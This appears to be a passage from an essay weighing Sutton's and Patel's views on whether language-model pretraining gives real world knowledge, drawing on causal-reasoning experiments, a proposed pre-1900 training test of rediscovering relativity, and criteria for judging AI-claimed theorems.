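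Results from the harder machine also suggest what models take from text. According to *Separable Pathways for Causal Reasoning* (2026), a 2025 study found that language model agents reliably worked out machines that need one object but failed on machines that need several. Adults have the same bias when they can only watch, and young children mostly don't. One possible reason is that adults wrote nearly all the text, so the models picked up this assumption along with the knowledge, as one would expect of a cultural record.

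*CausalGame* (2026) tested language model agents on larger problems, in interactive games where a correlation is easily mistaken for a cause, and none of them showed reliable causal thinking. GPT-5's success with four objects and two possible rules therefore shows that a model can find a hidden fact by experiment when the problem is small and tidy, which a library can't do. But GPT-5's training went well beyond predicting text, so the result doesn't show what pretraining alone can do. The conversation also leaves its weights unchanged, so it hasn't learned anything about the machine that it could use the next day.

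### Predicting people and predicting events

Sutton also objects to this lack of lasting change. His deeper complaint, in his interview with Patel, is that text supplies no ground truth, meaning nothing that settles whether the learner was right. He says a language model can only predict what a person would say, whereas a model of the world lets you predict what will happen. He therefore thinks pretraining can't even give a system prior knowledge, because prior knowledge is a first guess about the truth, and in this setup there is no truth for the guess to be about.

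Patel answered that next-token training consists of predicting what comes next and updating on the surprise. Sutton replied that the next token is what the model should say, not the world's response.

Suppose that everything a model read about cassava came from cooks who judged the root by its taste. A model that predicted their text perfectly would describe the root as safe once the bitterness had gone, and people who followed that advice for years could develop goitre. Pretraining would not expose the mistake, because the model's loss would already be as low as possible.

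But if the text also included doctors' notes about patients with goitre, the model would have to predict those too, and what the doctors wrote depended partly on what the root had done. Some texts record events more directly. In a weather diary, or in the software agents' logs that the K2 Team trained on, the next line is often what happened next. Sutton therefore goes too far in claiming that pretraining involves no prediction of what will happen, though he is right that it never tests anything the model itself says or does.

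In his later post, Patel accepts that a pretrained model learns what a human was likely to say, but he thinks it matters more whether this helps the model learn from ground truth afterwards. His evidence includes models that learned through reinforcement learning to write whole working applications, which he thinks also needed a pretrained start. Whether to call the starting point a "world model" or a model of humans seems to him mostly a dispute about words.

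This changes the subject from what a pretrained model is to what it is good for, and on that point the evidence favours Patel, at least where a program can check the answers. Sutton said of mathematics that working out what follows from assumptions is like planning, whereas the empirical world "has to be learned" from consequences. If he is right, success in mathematics is weak evidence of success in physics or medicine.

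### A model that has read nothing after 1900

The thought experiment about relativity that Patel offers on Sutton's behalf is an awkward one for Sutton. Much of what Einstein needed was in print by 1900, including Maxwell's equations for light and the 1887 experiment in which Michelson and Morley failed to detect the Earth's motion through the ether, the medium that supposedly carried light. Einstein's 1905 paper reported no experiment of his own. He learned the relevant facts largely from other people's records.

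A model would face a different obstacle, because pretraining would push it towards the wrong answer. Physicists in 1900 mostly wrote as if the ether existed. A model trained on their work would assign a high probability to the ether and a very low one to the idea that two observers could disagree about whether two events happened at the same time. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay argues more generally that models trained to do well on average do worse on anything really new, and may give no sign of it.

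Training on outcomes could make a language model more likely to produce an unlikely idea, but only if some outcome favoured that idea. The physicist Hendrik Lorentz developed a theory that kept the ether and came to make the same predictions as Einstein's special relativity, so a reward for predicting experiments correctly would have been the same for both. Physicists preferred Einstein's theory mainly because it was simpler.

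Developers can train a model only on old text, so a real test is possible, but it would be easy to get wrong:

- Leaks. Scans of old books often include modern introductions and notes, and digital archives contain wrong dates. A few stray pages could give the answer away.
- Size. The text that survives from before 1900 is far smaller than a modern corpus. A model might fail simply because it had read too little.
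- The question. Anyone who asks the model whether time could pass at different rates for different observers has already done much of Einstein's work for it.
- The score. Relativity is only one discovery. It would be fairer to ask for, say, fifty findings of the following decades, including some that several people reached independently, and to compare the model's guesses with what physicists of 1900 expected.

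It would also help to train one copy of the model further on problems that people had solved by 1900. If that copy found more of the later results than the original, this would support Patel's claim that text prepares a model to learn from outcomes. If the original did well without the further training, this would cast doubt on the comparison with a library.

### New theorems

A new theorem with a correct proof is a discovery, whoever or whatever produced it. The comparison with a library has no room for one, unless the proof was already on a shelf somewhere. When a company announces that its model has proved something new, three things need checking:

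- Whether the proof is correct. If the proof is in a formal language, a program can check every line, and nobody has to trust the model or the company. An ordinary written proof needs mathematicians with no stake in the result to read it, which can take months.
- Whether it proves the right thing. A checking program confirms only that the proof establishes the formal statement. If that statement differs slightly from what mathematicians meant, it may be much easier to prove.
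- Whether it is new. Ramanujan rediscovered known results without having seen them, but a model that has read most of the mathematics on the web may well have seen the proof it produces.

The International Mathematical Olympiad gold medal that Patel cites can't meet the last of these conditions, because the people who set the problems already had solutions. The medal is evidence of skill but only weak evidence of discovery.

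Even a theorem that met all three conditions wouldn't show what pretraining does alone, because the models that won gold also went through reinforcement learning, as did DeepMind's AlphaProof. A new theorem from such a system would count against calling the whole system a library. But it wouldn't contradict Farrell and colleagues' description of a model that has only been pretrained, and Sutton already treats mathematics as a special case. Farrell and colleagues and Sutton would have more to explain if a model chose its own tests for an open question about nature, as GPT-5 did with the four objects, and reached an answer that other laboratories could confirm.
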